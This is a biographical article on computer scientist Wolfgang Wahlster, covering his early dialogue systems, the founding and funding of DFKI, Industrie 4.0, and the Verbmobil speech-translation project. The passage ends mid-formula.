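# Wolfgang Wahlster: computer scientist and founding director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence

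## Studies in Hamburg and a chair in Saarbrücken, 1972 to 1987

Wolfgang Wahlster, born in Saarbrücken in 1953, is a German computer scientist who studies conversation between people and computers. He became a professor at Saarland University in 1982. He was the founding scientific director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit company owned jointly by firms and public institutions, and led it as chief executive until 2019.

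A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language. This is harder than answering isolated questions because people use words like "it" without saying what they refer to, leave out parts of a sentence that the previous one supplied, and ask for reasons. Programmers have broadly used either symbolic methods, which work with rules, grammars and facts that people have written, or statistical methods, which estimate probabilities from large collections of examples. West German researchers were trying both when Wahlster started out. Rieger, in *Fuzzy Representation Systems in Linguistic Semantics*, computed word meanings from the text of East and West German newspapers. Wahlster used symbolic methods in his work in Hamburg.

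Wahlster studied computer science, physics and theoretical linguistics at the University of Hamburg from 1972 to 1977 and received his diploma in computer science, according to the curriculum vitae published by the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians, *Lebenslauf des 1. Vizepräsidenten* (2020). The German National Merit Foundation supported him throughout with a scholarship that, according to DFKI's *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. mult. Wolfgang Wahlster*, goes to 0.25% of German students. In Saarland University's *Wolfgang Wahlster awarded the Konrad Zuse Medal* (2025), he recalled that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's early ideas on programming a chess computer had inspired him as a student. He dated his first published results on dialogue systems to 1975, when he was at most 22 and two years away from his diploma.

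In the same year, Walther von Hahn's group in Hamburg began its work on simulating a human conversation partner. West Germany was some way behind the United States. Members of one group, reporting on a visit to American laboratories in late 1975, hoped to catch up within five years. Eisenberg (1978), in *Was hat künstliche Intelligenz mit natürlicher Sprache zu tun*, described such groups as unstable because nobody knew how long any of them could carry on.

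### HAM-RPM: from a typed question to an answer

Von Hahn's group belonged to the university's department of German, and its program was called HAM-RPM. Wahlster and von Hahn published a paper on extensions to it in 1976, while Wahlster was still a student. From 1978 to 1982, Wahlster held a research post on the project.

HAM-RPM conversed in typed colloquial German about one of three small scenes: two living rooms, and a street with cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. It worked from files giving each object's properties, its position on a grid and how conspicuous it was, though the group staged the conversation as if the program were looking at the scene. *The Anatomy of the Natural Language Dialogue System HAM-RPM*, by von Hahn, Hoeppner and colleagues, is the fullest account and lists a vocabulary of about 500 words, about 100 idioms, 50 rules for word order and 24 rules of syntax. Replies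 took one to fifteen seconds.

In one session they had the program print its intermediate results for a question with a typing error: "What's behind the lahdy which is next to the yellow and old car?" The original German question misspelled "Dame" as "Dahme".

The program first reduced each word to its stem and looked it up in the lexicon. When it did not find "Dahme", it typed a question about the word's meaning. The user answered that it should have been "Dame". That word was also missing from the lexicon, so the program typed a second question, and the user explained that it meant the same as "Frau" (woman). The program stored both answers and went on.

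Next the program had to work out which woman the user meant. It searched the scene for a woman beside an old yellow car, found one, and replaced the whole phrase with her internal name, FRAU1. The group had put this step before the grammatical analysis because further analysis would be pointless if a phrase matched nothing in the scene. In another session, when a user asked whether the program could drink the whisky, it stopped there and replied that there was no whisky in the scene.

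Four elements were now left: "what", "stand", "behind" and FRAU1. The syntax rules combined "behind" with FRAU1, then added the verb, then the question word, until the whole string counted as a sentence. A further set of patterns turned the sentence into a triple,

(empty, FRAU1, behind),

in which the empty place stood for the thing to be found.

To fill it the program imitated a person looking around. The group had computed in advance, for every point on the grid, which objects someone glancing at that point would notice. HAM-RPM sampled points behind the woman, nearest first, and gave each object it found there a score:

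score = fit × (conspicuousness + prominence in the conversation so far)

Here "fit" is the degree to which the object is behind the woman. A large object slightly off to the side could therefore rank above a small one in exactly the right place, much as it would in a human description. The printout for this question lists two candidates, a car with the value 0.875 and a traffic light with 0.35.

HAM-RPM normally named only the best candidate and kept the others in case the user asked "and what else?". To describe the car so that the user could pick it out, the system looked for a property that the other cars lacked, preferring colour to size and age when several would do. The last component added the article and the German endings to produce the answer "Der braune Personenwagen" (the brown car).

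This was a lot of processing for a small result, and the group was open about the program's weaknesses. The program treated almost every opening remark as a question and could form sentences only in the singular and the present tense. The triples were too simple for several important kinds of question, and von Hahn and colleagues called them a bottleneck for the whole system. The parser had hardly changed since 1975. The group preferred a complete program with some provisional parts to one excellent part, because only a complete program shows how the parts affect one another.

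### How a program can justify an uncertain answer

Wahlster's 1981 doctoral thesis, supervised by Wilfried Brauer, dealt with how a program can explain conclusions that go beyond its stored facts. Everyday reasoning relies on rules that are only usually or roughly true, so a conclusion may well be wrong, and a listener can do little with it without knowing its basis. Wahlster (1981) published his design for an explanation component, the part of an AI system that tells the user why it reached a conclusion, in *Natürlichsprachliche Argumentation in Dialogsystemen*, a book of some 200 pages.

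A year earlier, Wahlster's *Towards a Computational Model for the Semantics of Why-Questions* had described the sources of the uncertainty. The rule may be weak, its conditions may be only partly met, or it may be only partly relevant to the case. When several independent rules support the same conclusion, a good explanation should be able to offer more than one reason.

The group's standard example is a glass of apple juice in the living room. A user asks whether the program likes it. The program cannot taste anything, so it turns to a rule: a drink is tasty if it is sweet and non-alcoholic. In its files it finds three facts, each with a number between 0 and 1:

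- apple juice is sweet: 0.6
- apple juice is a juice: 1.0
- juice is non-alcoholic: 1.0

The numbers are not probabilities that anyone had measured. They come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, and the 0.6 expresses somebody's experience that apple juice is often sweet and sometimes sour. From the second and third facts the program infers that apple juice is non-alcoholic, with the value 1.0. A conclusion is only as strong as its weakest condition, which gives

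min(0.6, 1.0) = 0.6.

The program puts this value into words as "I think so". (Von Hahn and colleagues give 0.6 in their text and 0.7 in the accompanying diagram; the reasoning is the same.)

While the inference runs, a supervising procedure writes each step into a separate memory. If the user asks why, the program looks up the conditions it used and replies that apple juice is often sweet and that it is non-alcoholic. The program translates the number into the word "often". If the user asks why again, the program skips the sweetness, which it had looked up, and explains the part it had inferred, that apple juice is non-alcoholic because it is a juice and juice is non-alcoholic. When it has no steps left, it answers "It's obvious."

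An explanation that recites every step is tiresome, so the component also had to choose which steps to mention. *Glancing, Referring and Explaining in the Dialogue System HAM-RPM*, by Wahlster, Jameson and Hoeppner, gives an example in which the user asks whether a parking zone hidden from view is tarred. The program concludes that it probably is, because a parking zone is in a sense part of a street, a street is a thoroughfare, and thoroughfares are usually tarred. The program mentioned the least certain steps first, on the hypothesis that listeners most want to hear about these. It would probably not mention that a street is a thoroughfare.

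Explanation components existed before this one, and Wahlster's 1980 survey lists ten others, including those of MYCIN, a medical program for bacterial infections, and SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program about a world of toy blocks. In SHRDLU, every rule had to contain its own commands for recording what it did. The Hamburg group moved the recording into the supervising procedure, which kept the rules readable. Wahlster also claimed two improvements over BLAH, one of the most advanced of the others: the ability to express uncertainty about a reason and to give several reasons for one conclusion.

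Wahlster also noticed that a repeated "why?" is ambiguous. Suppose the program's answer is that a Mercedes is cheap because it needs repairs. "Why?" may mean "why does it need repairs?", and the answer is that the rear axle is bent. If the user asks "why?" again, they may want to know what a bent axle has to do with the car as a whole. The fitting answer is then the rule that a machine needs repairs when one of its parts does. HAM-RPM could put its rules into words for this purpose.

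The design's main strength is that the explanation comes from the same steps as the answer, so the program cannot substitute a better-sounding reason afterwards. But it can explain only answers that it reached by inference. One user asked HAM-RPM about Marilyn Monroe, whose picture hung on the living-room wall, and whether it found her pretty. It said yes, and when the user asked why, it answered "It's obvious", the stock reply when there was no inference to report. Wahlster continued to believe that an AI system should be able to account for its conclusions, and he later demanded this of AI in general.

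### The comparison with ChatGPT

In 2025, Wahlster described the dialogue systems he had written about in his first publication, in 1975, as the kind that people now know through ChatGPT. (Saarland University published the remark in a machine translation, so the exact wording is not very reliable.) The comparison is fair as far as the aim goes. HAM-RPM was meant for ordinary users and ordinary German, and it dealt with things that still make a conversation feel natural. After a question about whether a table was damaged, a user could type "Intact then?" and then "And the chair?", and the program filled in the rest from the earlier conversation.

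HAM-RPM and ChatGPT use different methods. People wrote HAM-RPM's rules and facts one by one, and it could discuss almost nothing outside its three scenes. ChatGPT runs on a neural network that developers train on enormous quantities of text, so its method is statistical and in that respect closer to Rieger's calculations from newspapers. ChatGPT can discuss nearly anything, but when a user asks for its reasons, it generates more text, which need not match the computation behind the first answer, whereas HAM-RPM could show the rule it had used. Wahlster can claim to have worked early on the same problem, but the solution that made the problem famous did not grow out of his rules.

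### Saarbrücken: user models and moving pictures

In 1982, aged 29, Wahlster returned to his birthplace, Saarbrücken, as a professor at Saarland University. GDNÄ lists him as holding a chair of artificial intelligence until 2019, while DFKI lists a professorship of computer science until 2018. The artificial intelligence title may date from later, since DFKI's *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019) calls Jörg Siekmann, who took up his post in Kaiserslautern in 1983, Germany's first professor of artificial intelligence.

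One of his main subjects now was the user model, a system's stored assumptions about what its user knows, believes and wants. HAM-RPM had only the beginnings of one. It counted how often a user asked for reasons, and after the third request it gave them without being asked. Wahlster and colleagues had already conceded in 1978 that a good explanation would require the system to understand exactly what the user had failed to grasp.

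Wahlster's paper on why-questions illustrates the use of such a model with a program that plays a hotel manager keen to let a room. When a caller asks whether the room has a big desk, the program asks why. If the caller has a lot of work to do, it calls the desk "fairly large"; if the caller hates big desks, it says the same desk "isn't particularly big". The example shows how much a helpful answer depends on the user's purpose and, though Wahlster does not dwell on it, how easily the same knowledge serves the seller.

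The hotel became one of three domains for HAM-ANS, the Hamburg successor to HAM-RPM. *Beyond Domain-Independence* (Hoeppner, Christaller and colleagues, 1983), which Wahlster co-authored, presented the system. HAM-ANS still took typed German. It could negotiate a room reservation and answer questions about traffic at a street crossing and about a database of fishery records. The aim was to see how much of one core program could serve such different purposes. Wahlster and Alfred Kobsa later edited a volume on user models in dialogue systems, published in 1989.

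The other subject was movement. In HAM-RPM's street scene, only the traffic lights changed, every two minutes. Von Hahn, Hoeppner and colleagues had already named the description of moving objects in a sequence of pictures as a goal in *HAM-RPM* (1978). In Saarbrücken this became the project VITRA (Visual Translator), whose programs described image sequences in words. They too covered a narrow range of material, chiefly street traffic and short passages of football. In football commentary, unlike the description of a still scene, the program must choose what to mention while the move is still going on. When Linköping University in Sweden honoured Wahlster in 1998, its stated grounds included user modelling and the verbal description of images, according to Universität des Saarlandes' *Professor Dr. Wolfgang Wahlster* (1998).

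According to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae Wahlster*, Karlsruhe and, in 1985, Hamburg offered him professorships, but he declined both and stayed in Saarbrücken. In 1985 he also joined the board of a research centre for knowledge-based systems, which the German Research Foundation funded for the next ten years. In 1987, a year before DFKI was founded, he was a visiting professor at Berkeley.

Over his career, Wahlster has supervised 77 doctoral dissertations, and 22 of those graduates are now professors, according to a count Saarland University published in 2025. Bernhard Nebel, a co-author on HAM-ANS, went on to a chair at Freiburg, where he works on how programs represent knowledge and plan their actions. Elisabeth André led projects on multimedia interfaces at DFKI and has held a chair at Augsburg since 2001. She studies the interaction between people and machines, a field close to her supervisor's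 early work.

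## Founding and leading DFKI, 1988 to 2019

In the mid-1980s, AI became a matter of industrial policy in West Germany. Japan had an institute organising its "fifth generation" computer programme, and the United States had centres where companies and academics did research together. Heinz Riesenhuber, the research minister, wanted something similar. The historian Jakob Tschandl describes what followed in a chapter of Seising's *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023).

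The ministry was already paying companies and research institutes to work together on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow field such as fault diagnosis. These projects started slowly. Researchers wrote their programs in LISP, which German companies hardly used, and teaching it to the industrial partners took up a good part of the time in one project.

In October 1985 a committee under Hans-Joachim Queisser advised Riesenhuber on how to organise information technology research. The committee wanted researchers to spend at least three years but no more than ten on a subject, and to be free to take their knowledge to another firm or a company of their own. The following year Steffen Isensee, the official in charge of AI, told researchers that the ministry planned a national centre.

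Researchers learned at a meeting in the ministry on 27 August 1986 that industry and the ministry would finance the centre jointly, and that the ministry would withdraw after 10 to 15 years. Isensee called the planned withdrawal a "Sollbruchstelle", an engineering term for the point where a part is designed to break. He argued that a permanent institute's subject could become outdated while its staff, who could not be moved to other work, continued to cost money. Tschandl suspects that Isensee meant the GMD, the state's large computing research centre near Bonn.

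The researchers liked the idea of bringing the branches of AI together. They disagreed with the ministry mainly over fixed-term contracts. They also thought the proposed topics were too short-term, since these included expert systems and databases that draw inferences but left out computer vision, robotics and knowledge representation. And they doubted that the country could spare more than 20 qualified scientists for a centre without harming the universities.

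Wahlster chaired the German AI association from 1986 to 1988, while this was under discussion. In 1987 he wrote the programme for the new centre with Jörg Siekmann and Michael Richter. DFKI's *AI pioneer, professor, editor*, a tribute to Siekmann, quotes the programme's aim of building "intelligent specialist systems" that would combine expert knowledge with a certain "everyday intelligence". Wahlster knew from HAM-RPM that everyday intelligence was difficult to build, and it was well beyond what companies could expect to buy soon.

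DFKI was founded on 4 July 1988. Siekmann became its fifth employee and built up a department for automated reasoning and systems of cooperating programs, which he led for 20 years. In the title of his 1988 article *Das Deutsche Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz (DFKI)*, Isensee called the centre a novelty in research policy.

DFKI opened in two towns, Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, most likely because the people and the money were in both places. Siekmann taught in Kaiserslautern, in Rhineland-Palatinate, and Wahlster in Saarbrücken, in neighbouring Saarland. According to DFKI (2019), both states began investing in AI research in the 1980s alongside the federal government. Tschandl also mentions a political conflict over the location of AI centres, which led several states to found their own, but gives no details.

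### How the partnership works

DFKI is a non-profit, so its owners cannot draw profits from it, but they get contact with the research and a say in how the company is run. *HYPERBIS* (Malburg and Bleisinger, 1989) lists the eleven founding shareholders: the companies ADV/Orga, AEG, IBM, Insiders, Krupp-Atlas, Mannesmann-Kienzle, Nixdorf, Philips and Siemens, and two publicly funded research organisations, the Fraunhofer society and the GMD. The GMD thus became part-owner of a competitor, since both institutions were supposed to work between basic research and finished products.

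Of DFKI's eleven founding shareholders, only Fraunhofer remained in 2018. ADV/Orga ran into financial trouble, and a French group took it over in 1990. Siemens was still a shareholder when the telecommunications company Alcatel SEL bought a share in 1998. DFKI's *Company Profile* (2018) lists 24 shareholders, including BMW, Google, Intel, Microsoft, SAP, Volkswagen and the universities of Kaiserslautern, Saarland and Bremen.

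DFKI's project funds come from the European Union, federal ministries, the states, the German Research Foundation and companies. Unlike a fixed state budget, which an institute can count on every year and divide as it chooses, project money pays for a defined piece of work and stops when the work ends. The 2018 profile lists more than 242 projects, against a 2017 budget of 45.9 million euros, or less than 200,000 euros per project. The directors must therefore constantly find new projects to keep their staff.

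A board of outside experts from several countries audits the progress and results of DFKI's state-funded projects twice a year. The research ministry also evaluates DFKI periodically, including in 2016. DFKI mentions no such audit for work commissioned by companies, which the customer presumably judges. Companies and state governments have seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the chief executive.

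DFKI produces prototypes, patentable solutions and what it calls product functions, which are parts that a customer can build into a product. Its staff also take knowledge with them when they move to jobs in industry or found companies. DFKI keeps a share in some of these companies. DFKI (2017) lists holdings in four firms, and the lists for the next two years have three and then two. *Wolfgang Wahlster*, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence's page on him as a fellow, credits DFKI with more than 100 successful spin-offs but does not name them or explain what counts as success.

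### Did industry set the agenda?

The researchers had feared in 1986 that a centre of this kind would work mainly on what companies wanted soon. RICAIP's *DFKI*, a partner project's friendly description of the institute, supports this concern and states without complaint that the big companies among the shareholders determine the focus of its research.

In 1994 the consultants Arthur D. Little reviewed ten years of the ministry's AI funding, including its funding of DFKI. They rated the building up of research above average, the transfer of results to industry below average, and commercial use unsatisfactory. Industry's share of the work then grew quickly. DFKI (1998) reported that orders from companies had risen by more than 35% a year over the previous three years, but did not say how small they had been at the start.

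Long projects were also possible with project funding. Verbmobil, the speech translation project that Wahlster directed, lasted from 1993 to 2000. But it needed a ministry willing to pay for that long, and research on a subject without such a funder would have been harder to pursue at DFKI than at a university.

The best argument for the model is that DFKI could change its research focus. Expert systems disappointed their buyers, and the boom ended in the early 1990s. By 1998 DFKI was advertising its strengths in language technology, user interfaces, information management, software verification and cooperating systems. The GMD, which had a more permanent structure, failed to convince the government that it was still needed, and its institutes had passed to Fraunhofer by 2001. Riesenhuber had argued in 1988 that research institutions tend to outlive their tasks, and that founders should consider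 from the start how an institution will end.

Bernd Reuse took over Isensee's section of the ministry in Bonn in 1991 and, according to Thomas Christaller, wanted to concentrate all federally funded AI research in West Germany at DFKI. Christaller noticed that the ministry stopped approving applications from his group at the GMD. He had worked with Wahlster on HAM-ANS and now led the rival group, so he was well informed but not neutral. If he is right, DFKI owed part of its rise to the ministry's decision to favor it.

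The 1986 plan called for the ministry to withdraw some time between 1998 and 2003, but this did not happen in the way Isensee had described. Thirty years after the founding, the ministry was still paying for projects and evaluating the institute. The centre had been planned as temporary but was still operating, and it had to apply for much of its money.

### Two posts, and the growth of the institute

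Wahlster became a scientific director of DFKI in 1988, building up and leading a research department, as Siekmann also did. Only later did he become chief executive, responsible for the whole company. His DFKI profile dates that appointment to 1996, whereas his curriculum vitae at GDNÄ lists him as founding scientific director until 1997 and chief executive from then on. The later date is better supported, since DFKI (2019) also used it when he stepped down, crediting him with 22 years in the top post. He was therefore not responsible as chief executive for the institute's growth during most of its first decade.

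The figures below come from DFKI's own publications. The table has two rows for 2018 because *Company Profile* (2019) and a later version of it give different figures for that year.

| Year | Budget | Professional staff | Student staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 24 million marks (12 million euros) | about 100 researchers | not given |
| 2016 | 44.1 million euros | 512 | 403 |
| 2017 | 45.9 million euros | 539 | 415 |
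| 2018, first version | about 49 million euros | 567 | 452 |
| 2018, second version | 48.8 million euros | 620 | 460 |

While Wahlster was chief executive, DFKI's budget roughly quadrupled, without adjusting for inflation. The staff figures are harder to compare because the later ones include administrators. The difference between 567 and 620 may be due to a newer count in the second profile, which came out later in 2019. Both profiles print their number under the heading "2018" but also give it as the number of people working there "at present".

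According to the Hessian centre's page, DFKI had more than 1,000 employees by 2019. This is correct if students are included, since the two versions add up to 1,019 and 1,080. Without students, DFKI had a little over 600 employees. Totals above 1,200 date from after Wahlster's tenure. DFKI's tribute to Siekmann, published when Antonio Krüger was already chief executive, gives 1,250. DFKI's current *Company Profile* lists about 960 staff and 600 students.

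DFKI's count of former staff members who had become professors rose from 96 in the 2018 profile to more than 140 a year later. So many appointments in one year are unlikely, and DFKI may have changed how it counted.

The claim that DFKI is the largest AI institute in the world is less well supported. CyberDB's *DFKI*, an entry in a commercial directory, calls it the biggest research centre worldwide for AI and its application, while the Hessian centre calls it only one of the largest. Neither gives a figure for any other institute. The ranking would depend on whether one counted students, university departments and the laboratories of companies such as Google, which is a DFKI shareholder. DFKI's profiles of 2018 and 2019 claim only that it leads Germany in commercial software technology that uses AI.

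### Advising the government: Industrie 4.0

From 2006 to 2014 Wahlster was the academic adviser on information and communication technology in the Research Union, a group from business and science that advised Angela Merkel's government on research policy. The group's best-known initiative is Industrie 4.0, the German programme to network the machines, products and software in factories.

The economic argument was about wages and competition. Manufacturing earned Germany a trade surplus of more than 100 billion euros in 2011, according to *Deutschlands Zukunft als Produktionsstandort sichern* (2012), a set of recommendations for the programme. Asian competitors were catching up, and customers wanted more customized products at no extra cost. Factories that make long runs of one product are badly suited to meeting that demand.

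On 1 April 2011, in time for the Hanover trade fair, Wahlster, Henning Kagermann and Wolf-Dieter Lukas presented the idea to the public in the engineers' weekly VDI nachrichten. They counted three earlier industrial revolutions: machines at the end of the 18th century, mass production with electric power from around 1900, and automation by electronics from the mid-1970s. The fourth would come from connecting physical things to the internet. They wanted Germany to be the leading supplier in this market by 2020.

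Their main technical proposal was to have the unfinished product direct the machines, a job done by a central system in an ordinary automated plant. The product carries a small digital memory that holds the instructions for making it. Wahlster explained the rest of the process in an interview in *Environmentally friendly and sophisticated production*, published by the automation equipment maker Festo. Each machine contains a web server the size of a sugar lump that makes its functions available on the factory's network. A mobile carrier takes the workpiece to a machine that can perform the next step, the machine receives the instructions, and the process repeats until the product is finished. Two different products can therefore follow each other without anyone reprogramming the line.

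The article named two advantages. Sensors on site can detect a fault and trigger a response at once. Local processing also keeps detail that a central system loses when it condenses the data from hundreds of machines. The article gave no measurements for either advantage.

This works only if equipment from different makers can exchange data. Wahlster wanted to replace the many incompatible wiring systems in factories with the ordinary internet protocol. That lets a drill receive a message, but its software must also interpret the message correctly, so the plan included standard descriptions of what each machine and product can do. The article also called for new multimodal interfaces, which combine speech with other channels, to let workers use the product memories. The descriptions and interfaces are closest to Wahlster's own research, though the article does not identify each author's contribution.

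Wahlster's DFKI profile calls him the "scientific father" of Industrie 4.0 and says he proposed it to the government in 2010. The Hessian centre's page says he coined the concept that year. Records from the time suggest that a group was responsible. The Research Union's section for communication recommended the project on 25 January 2011. Kagermann, the section's spokesman, had standing with industry as president of the engineering academy acatech and, until 2009, head of the software company SAP. Lukas ran the research ministry's department for key technologies, where the idea needed a supporter to become policy. acatech (2023) names Wahlster, Kagermann and Lukas as the founding fathers of Industrie 4.0.

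Wahlster may well have proposed the idea in 2010, before the section's formal recommendation, but the published accounts of that year were written later by institutions that honour or employ him, so "co-originator" is the safest description. The detailed plan was also joint work. Kagermann, Wahlster and Johannes Helbig of Deutsche Post published the working group's final report, *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0*, in 2013.

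Wahlster's position was awkward because he was advising on the subject while his own institute could apply for the money such a programme would release. His profile lists BaSys 4.0, a project funded by the research ministry to develop a software architecture for these factories. The Research Union drew its members from business and science, so some overlap between advisers and applicants was hard to avoid.

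### The succession in 2019

DFKI began looking for a successor in 2017 and advertised the post internationally. Wahlster retired from his chair at the end of 2018 and handed over the institute on 1 February 2019, staying on as an adviser. Jana Koehler, who had been a research assistant at DFKI from 1990 to 1996, succeeded him in both posts. She had since worked at IBM's laboratory near Zurich and for the company Schindler, and was a professor in Lucerne when DFKI chose her. Her research combined AI planning with business process management.

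Koehler led DFKI for nine months. On 7 November 2019 the supervisory board appointed Antonio Krüger to replace her, and DFKI (2019) described her departure as mutually agreed. Koehler said the job had left her too little time for research, and the announcement gives no other reason for her short term. The board's chairman praised her work, and she stayed at DFKI to head a new department for algorithms in business and production.

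Krüger was an internal candidate who had earned his doctorate at Saarland University in 1999 and already ran a DFKI laboratory for retail technology. He works on user models and intelligent interfaces, both of which Wahlster had studied earlier. DFKI's budget kept growing under him, from 56.6 million euros in 2019 to an estimated 82.8 million in 2022, according to DFKI (2022).

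## Speech translation and the German Future Prize, 1989 to 2007

One of Wahlster's first projects at DFKI was WIP, which began in 1989 and planned presentations that combined text and pictures. Its best-known task was to produce instructions for an espresso machine. Given a goal, such as getting the reader to fill the water tank, WIP selected which facts to put in a sentence and which in a drawing, then generated both. Because a single plan covered text and picture, a sentence could refer to something in the drawing. Elisabeth André was one of the main developers.

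WIP produced language but did not have to understand any. Wahlster's next large project, Verbmobil, had to handle conversations between two people.

### A translator for business meetings

Verbmobil ran from 1993 to 2000. *Verbmobil Translation of Face-To-Face Dialogs* (Wahlster, 1993) described the long-term aim as a portable device that people could take to a meeting. A German and a Japanese negotiator would speak English as far as they could and activate the device when they got stuck. In Wahlster's example, a German says "Let's meet again in June" and then switches to German to rule out a holiday, and the device adds "except on Whit Monday". The device therefore also had to follow the English conversation, including speech with foreign accents.

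The early versions covered only conversations in which two people agree on a date. The 1995 demonstrator had a vocabulary of 1,292 German words, according to DFKI's *Verbmobil*. By 2000 the German vocabulary had grown to about 10,000 words, and the topics included travel, hotels and computer maintenance. The system now translated in both directions between German and either English or Japanese. It ran on a workstation, and people could reach it by mobile phone.

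According to the University of Stuttgart's *Project Verbmobil*, the research ministry wanted Germany to take a leading international position in language technology. It commissioned two feasibility studies, one from a German consortium and one from Stanford, before calling for proposals in 1992. The first phase involved 29 partners with 150 researchers and engineers (Bub, Wahlster and Waibel, *Verbmobil*). They worked on three continents (Bub and Schwinn 1996, *VERBMOBIL*).

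The ministry paid 62.7 million marks for the first phase and 53.3 million for the second, a total of about 59 million euros. These figures come from *Large Spoken Language Dialogue Systems* (Becker 2002), a set of slides by a DFKI researcher who worked on the system. Companies invested another 32.6 million marks and spent about 20 million on related work. Public money covered just over two thirds of the total of 168.6 million marks.

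Wahlster was the project's scientific director. In 1992 he co-edited the plan that divided the work among the partners, and DFKI coordinated the project and assembled the system. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Aachen and at Daimler-Benz built the speech recognisers, those in Erlangen analysed intonation, and those in Bonn, Dresden and Bochum worked on the artificial voice. DW's *Another Step Closer to Artificial Intelligence*, a news report on the prize he later won, therefore gives him too much credit when it calls him the device's inventor.

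Getting these parts to work together was an achievement in itself, as the first prototype had 43 functional modules, which the groups wrote in eight programming languages. According to Bub and colleagues, the integration team began with dummy modules that only imitated the right inputs and outputs, then replaced them one by one. Each partner could therefore test its own module in a complete system from early on.

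### Hesitations and self-corrections

HAM-RPM's users typed their questions, so they had already separated the words and marked where a sentence ended. In speech, "am Montag" (on Monday) comes out as "amontag". Wahlster's lecture slides from the winter of 2002/03, *Perspektiven in der Sprachtechnologie*, include the example "So machen wir das vielleicht klappt es". Depending on where the speaker pauses, this means "We'll do it that way. Maybe it will work" or "Maybe we'll do it that way. Will it work?"

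People also correct themselves halfway through a word. Another of Wahlster's examples is "Wir treffen uns dann am Mon, äh, am Dienstag" ("We'll meet on Mon, er, on Tuesday"). A grammar of written German has no rule for such a sentence, and a literal translation would give the listener both days. According to Becker, 21% of the 79,562 turns (a turn is what one person says before the other replies) in the project's collection contained at least one self-correction.

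Self-corrections follow patterns. In 98% of cases the speaker took back fewer than five words, and the replacement was usually of the same kind. In a sample of 266 replaced verbs, 224 were replaced with another verb. The Erlangen group's program used these patterns. When the intonation suggested a break, the program compared up to four words before the break with up to four after it and looked for the most plausible replacement. In "I need a car next Tuesday oops Monday", it matched Monday with Tuesday and added the version "I need a car next Monday". It also kept the original in case the repair was wrong.

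### One sentence from microphone to loudspeaker

Becker's slides include the sentence "Wenn wir den Termin vorziehen, das würde mir gut passen" ("If we bring the appointment forward, that would suit me well"). This is spoken German even though it contains no hesitation, because in writing the verb "würde" would come directly after the comma.

The recogniser compared the sound with statistical models of words and of likely word sequences. It then passed on a network of possible words, each with a score, rather than choosing one wording at this stage. For an English sentence beginning "I am calling about the trip", for instance, the network contained both "calling" and "going".

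Next, the intonation module measured pitch, loudness, duration and pauses. For every word in the network, it estimated the probability that the speaker had stressed it, had ended a clause there or was asking a question. A boundary after "vorziehen" divides the example into two parts that the system could translate separately. Clause boundaries also saved time, because the grammar programs had fewer combinations to try.

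Five translation programs, which the project called engines, then worked in parallel. The most elaborate, semantic transfer, used symbolic methods. Three parsers analysed the grammar, and further programs turned the result into a formula for the meaning. A set of 18,088 rules converted these formulas between German and English, and a generator built the new sentence. This engine could use context to translate "Ich reserviere einen Platz" as "I will reserve a room" after talk of a hotel and "I will reserve a table" after talk of dinner.

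The dialogue-act engine was designed to do less. It used statistics to classify the speaker's intention, for example as a suggestion or a piece of information, picked out dates and places, and filled in a prepared sentence. This could work even when the recogniser made mistakes. In one case the recogniser transcribed "good so we will leave Hamburg on the first" as "I would so we were to leave Hamburg on the first". The engine's German translation was clumsy, but it had the right city and date.

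An example-based engine searched a store of human translations for the sentence most similar to the input and replaced details such as the day. The remaining two engines, from Aachen and Siemens, learned to translate from many examples. The Siemens engine began translating before the speaker had finished and inserted "I mean" when it had to correct itself.

Each engine gave its translation a confidence value between 0 and 100, but 70 from one engine could be worth less than 50 from another. Ćavar, Küssner and Tidhar, in *From Human Evaluation to Automatic Selection of Good Translations*, describe how they made the values comparable. They gave each engine two numbers, a and b, and calculated

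adjusted confidence = a × original confidence + b.

To find these numbers, they asked people to choose the best combination of translated parts for each of 240 turns. Each choice meant that the preferred combination should score higher than every alternative. These conditions sometimes contradicted one another, so a program looked for the values of a and b that satisfied as many as possible. For the example sentence, the selection module took the first half from semantic transfer and the second from the example-based engine. In one test, the module raised the share of turns that judges marked "good" by 27.8% over the best single engine.

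Finally, the system spoke the translation. It assembled the sentence from recordings of human speech, using the longest possible stretches to preserve the natural melody. Covering every word in every position and with every stress would have required about 80,000 recorded words, so the developers recorded typical phrases, and the program built any missing word from individual sounds.

### What the evaluations measured

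At the end of the first phase, Bub and colleagues reported that Verbmobil translated 74.2% of spontaneous German input. A test program fed recorded turns into the system, and professional interpreters judged the results on web pages. They accepted a translation as "approximately correct" if it was understandable and kept the original information. The whole evaluation covered about 20,000 turns. The test turns contained only words from the system's list of 2,461, which made the task easier than translating a real meeting.

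The prototype then had three translation methods, none of which got more than 51.9% of turns right alone. At least two methods were right in 48.8% of turns, and exactly one was right in another 12.3%, 8.1% and 5.0%, depending on the method. These figures add up to the headline result of 74.2%, which is therefore the share of turns for which at least one method was right. The system could have delivered that many correct translations only if the selection module always picked a correct one when available, which seems unlikely.

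Much of the progress came from speech recognition. The system recognised 45% of words in 1993 and 87% in 1996, and processing time fell from about 20 times the length of the speech to 5.7 times.

Walther von Hahn, who had led the HAM-RPM group, worked on the final evaluation at the University of Hamburg in spring 2000. This test was closer to real use, with two native speakers conversing only through Verbmobil. The recognisers got about 25% of words wrong, up from 13% in 1996, probably because the vocabulary was four times as large and the conversations were live.

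In *Verbmobil*, a book on the project that he edited and published in 2000, Wahlster reports that more than 80% of translations were approximately correct and 90% of dialogue tasks succeeded. The task success rate can be higher because people who receive a bad translation can ask again.

### The statistical engine from Aachen

The same evaluation compared the engines, and its result was awkward for a project that had put so much work into grammars. Ney, Och and Vogel, in *The RWTH System for Statistical Translation of Spoken Dialogues*, give these error rates for 5,069 turns from German to English and 4,136 in the other direction:

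| Engine | Wrong translations |
|---|---|
| Semantic transfer | 62% |
| Dialogue acts | 60% |
| Example-based | 52% |
| Statistical (Aachen) | 29% |

Hermann Ney's group in Aachen had built the statistical engine. It contained no grammar of German or English. For a German sentence f, it searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

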